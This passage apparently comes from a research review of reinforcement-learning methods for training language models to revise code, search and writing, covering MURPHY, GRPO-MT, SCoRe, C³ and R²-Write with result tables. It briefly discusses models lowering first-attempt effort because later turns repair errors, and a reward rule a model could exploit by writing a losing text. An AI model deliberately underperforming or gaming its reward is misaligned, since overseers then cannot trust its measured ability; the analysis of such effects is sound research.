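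These differences are close in size to the variation between runs, although both tests show the same direction. The loss may also depend on how the revisions are organised. The same IntraP model scored 86.9% on HumanEval under LATS, a scheme that searches over several candidate programs, but *MURPHY* reports no LATS score for the model trained on the full tree. A developer who selected models by one-shot accuracy would still have picked IntraP, and would probably have got the model that was worse at revising.

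### Sacrificed quality or an informative failure

First attempts got worse in some runs while final answers improved. GRPO-MT lowered Qwen3-1.7B's first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval from 74.2% to 70.3% but raised its accuracy after three attempts from 80.1% to 82.1%. ReVeal's first programs also got worse late in training when only the final program received a reward.

One explanation is that the model puts less effort into the first attempt, even when it could have solved the problem then, because a wrong first answer loses little reward if the next turn corrects it. SCoRe's bonus could make this worse if it were also credited to the first attempt, because a wrong answer followed by a correct one would then earn extra reward.

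A worse first attempt may also reflect a sensible risk. Suppose one program uses the right method but crashes on an empty list, with an error message that gives the line, while another uses a method that can't work. Both score zero on a strict checker, but the first needs only a small repair. *MURPHY* is designed around this difference between informative and uninformative failures, which GRPO-MT doesn't distinguish when they lead to the same final score.

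When a model writes GPU kernels, trying a risky but potentially fast design first can be worthwhile if later turns can fix a compilation error. Baronio and colleagues think that single-attempt training made their model aim for correct kernels and avoid such designs. Of the reward rules they tested, the discounted sum with γ = 0.4 produced a model with lower speed and correctness at the first turn but the most improvement over eight turns. Useful risk-taking could explain this result, but so could careless first attempts followed by easy repairs.

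The share of its first-attempt failures that a model repairs doesn't settle the question either. On HumanEval, revising produced a net gain equal to 23% of first-attempt failures for the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, 34% after MURPHY and 40% after GRPO-MT. GRPO-MT looks best partly because it failed more often on the first attempt, probably on some problems that it could easily have solved.

A better test would take problems that both models get wrong on the first attempt and have each model revise both sets of failed attempts. If the baseline repairs 20% of each set and the trained model repairs 30% of each, the trained model is better at revising, but its failed attempts are no more useful as starting points than the baseline's. If both models repair more of the trained model's failed attempts than of the baseline's, the trained model's attempts are more useful starting points.

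The same models should also try each problem again from scratch. If a fresh attempt succeeds as often as a revision, the failed attempt did not help the revision, and the model probably performed below its ability the first time.

Kumar and colleagues ran part of this test with MBPP-R, the fixed set of faulty programs on which Pair-SFT did well. Another model, PaLM 2, wrote the programs.

| Training of Gemini 1.0 Pro | Repaired, PaLM 2's failures (MBPP-R) | Repaired, own failures (HumanEval) |
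|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 17% |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 10% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 32% |

Pair-SFT and SCoRe are almost equally good at repairing PaLM 2's programs, but SCoRe repairs about three times as large a share of its own failures as Pair-SFT does. The comparison is rough because the two columns use different problems. MBPP-R also contains only faulty programs, so a model never has to decide whether a program needs repair. A fixed set of first attempts can measure skill at repair, but it can't show whether the model will use that skill on its own answers or whether its failures have become more informative. The test still needs one fixed model to revise the first attempts of all three.

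### Bad steps in successful rollouts

A good final answer can also hide a bad intermediate step. *C³* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that answer questions with a search tool. It uses rules to flag invalid actions, such as a search command with no closing tag, and query loops, in which the agent repeats an earlier search exactly or almost exactly.

In one PPO run, the rules flagged 63,511 tokens, and 29% of them had a positive advantage, which Jian and colleagues call misguided reinforcement. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the flagged text covers the whole turn, including reasoning that may be useful, and the other 71% of the tokens had no positive credit. An advantage also estimates a step's effect on the task's reward, not whether the step is good practice. A repeated search that doesn't affect the result is a routine turn, so the positive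 credit it gets in some rollouts cancels out over many.

Their method, C³, changes the advantages after PPO or another algorithm has computed them. If a flagged token has a positive advantage Â, C³ replaces it with

−c · q · Â

Here c is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the flagged action, and q is the severity, which is 0.5 for a near-repeat and 1 for everything else. An exact repeat with an advantage of +0.8 and an average probability of 0.9 gets −0.72. The correction is therefore strongest for flagged actions the model is confident about. Negative advantages, unflagged tokens, the reward and the value model's training targets do not change.

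C³ can only make flagged behaviour less likely, even when that behaviour helps. This seems safe for exact repeats of a query here, because the agent searches a fixed collection and the same query returns the same passages.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy is the average exact match on seven question sets. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each part of the reward separately.

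| Training | Accuracy | Questions with a query loop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 47.8% | 0.159% |
| PPO with a penalty at each flagged turn | 47.1% | 0.474% |
| PPO with C³ | 50.2% | 0.064% |
| GDPO | 48.4% | – |
| GDPO with C³ | 49.2% | – |

Turning the flags into reward penalties lowered average accuracy and tripled the rate of query loops. Jian and colleagues explain that a penalty enters the return before PPO estimates the advantages, so it can also affect tokens outside the bad step. For example, it may discourage the useful search that came before the repeated query.

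The comparison has a flaw, though. Jian and colleagues describe the PPO baseline as trained on outcomes only, but according to their appendix, the baseline subtracted the same penalties from the final reward. GDPO's reward also included them. If the appendix is right, the first two rows compare penalties applied at the end with penalties applied at the flagged turn, and every run uses the flags.

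The reason accuracy rose is also unclear. Query loops were rare in every run, and C³ removed them from only about 50 of 51,713 questions, too few to directly account for the 2.4-point gain. About two thirds of the gain under PPO came from a single question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy rose by 11.5 points. Under GDPO, accuracy on that set fell by 2.2 points. The method also depends heavily on how it measures confidence. Using each token's own probability instead of the average gave 45.2% accuracy, below the PPO baseline.

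On WebShop, the shopping task, C³ raised the best success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 67.4% to 70.8% under PPO and from 68.8% to 71.4% under GDPO. The run with turn penalties reached 69.0% and then collapsed to 11.2%, by which point 86% of its responses were cut off because the model had begun to write reasoning that never ended. The flagged behaviours had hardly changed, so the rules couldn't detect the failure. GDPO fell to 40.2% without C³ but only to 70.0% with it.

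When a model revises its answers, rules of this kind could flag a revision that repeats an answer that has just failed the tests, or a self-check with a false verdict. They would handle wrong first attempts poorly. In rollout A, C³ would reverse any positive credit for the first attempt, even if its failure was informative.

### Rewarding reflection only when the final text is good

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so neither the final text nor the steps before it can be checked exactly. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to criticise and revise its draft in its thinking before it gives the final text. This happens within a single output rather than across separate turns, but the problem of how to reward intermediate work is the same.

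A judge model compares the final text with a strong reference text. The answer reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A judge also examines each reflection, which scores +1 if it finds a real problem, proposes a suitable change and the final text makes that change. Otherwise it scores −1. The process reward is the average over all reflections. The total is

α · answer reward + (1 − α) · process reward

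if the answer reward is above zero, and zero otherwise. The condition prevents the model from earning a reward for good reflections that end in a bad text. It also means that a useful reflection earns nothing if the text still loses to the reference.

Under this rule, a text that ties with the reference but has bad reflections, with a process reward of −1, gets 1.5α − 1 in total. This is negative when α is below two thirds, so the model could do better by writing a text that loses.

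Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reflection and revision, then trained it with PPO.

| Training | WritingBench, final text | WritingBench, reflections | DeepResearch Gym, reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 80.7 | 0.586 | 0.541 |
| PPO, answer reward | 82.2 | 0.660 | 0.584 |
| PPO, answer and process rewards | 83.8 | 0.805 | 0.729 |

Rewarding only the final text improved the reflections, and the process reward produced a further gain about twice as large on WritingBench. The reflection scores use the same three criteria as the process reward, so some of that improvement may be specific to the judge. The final text improved by 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the two versions of PPO scored about the same on a translation test.

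The process reward also made the thinking about 20% shorter. Because this reward is an average, the model can raise it by leaving out weak reflections but not by adding more of average quality.
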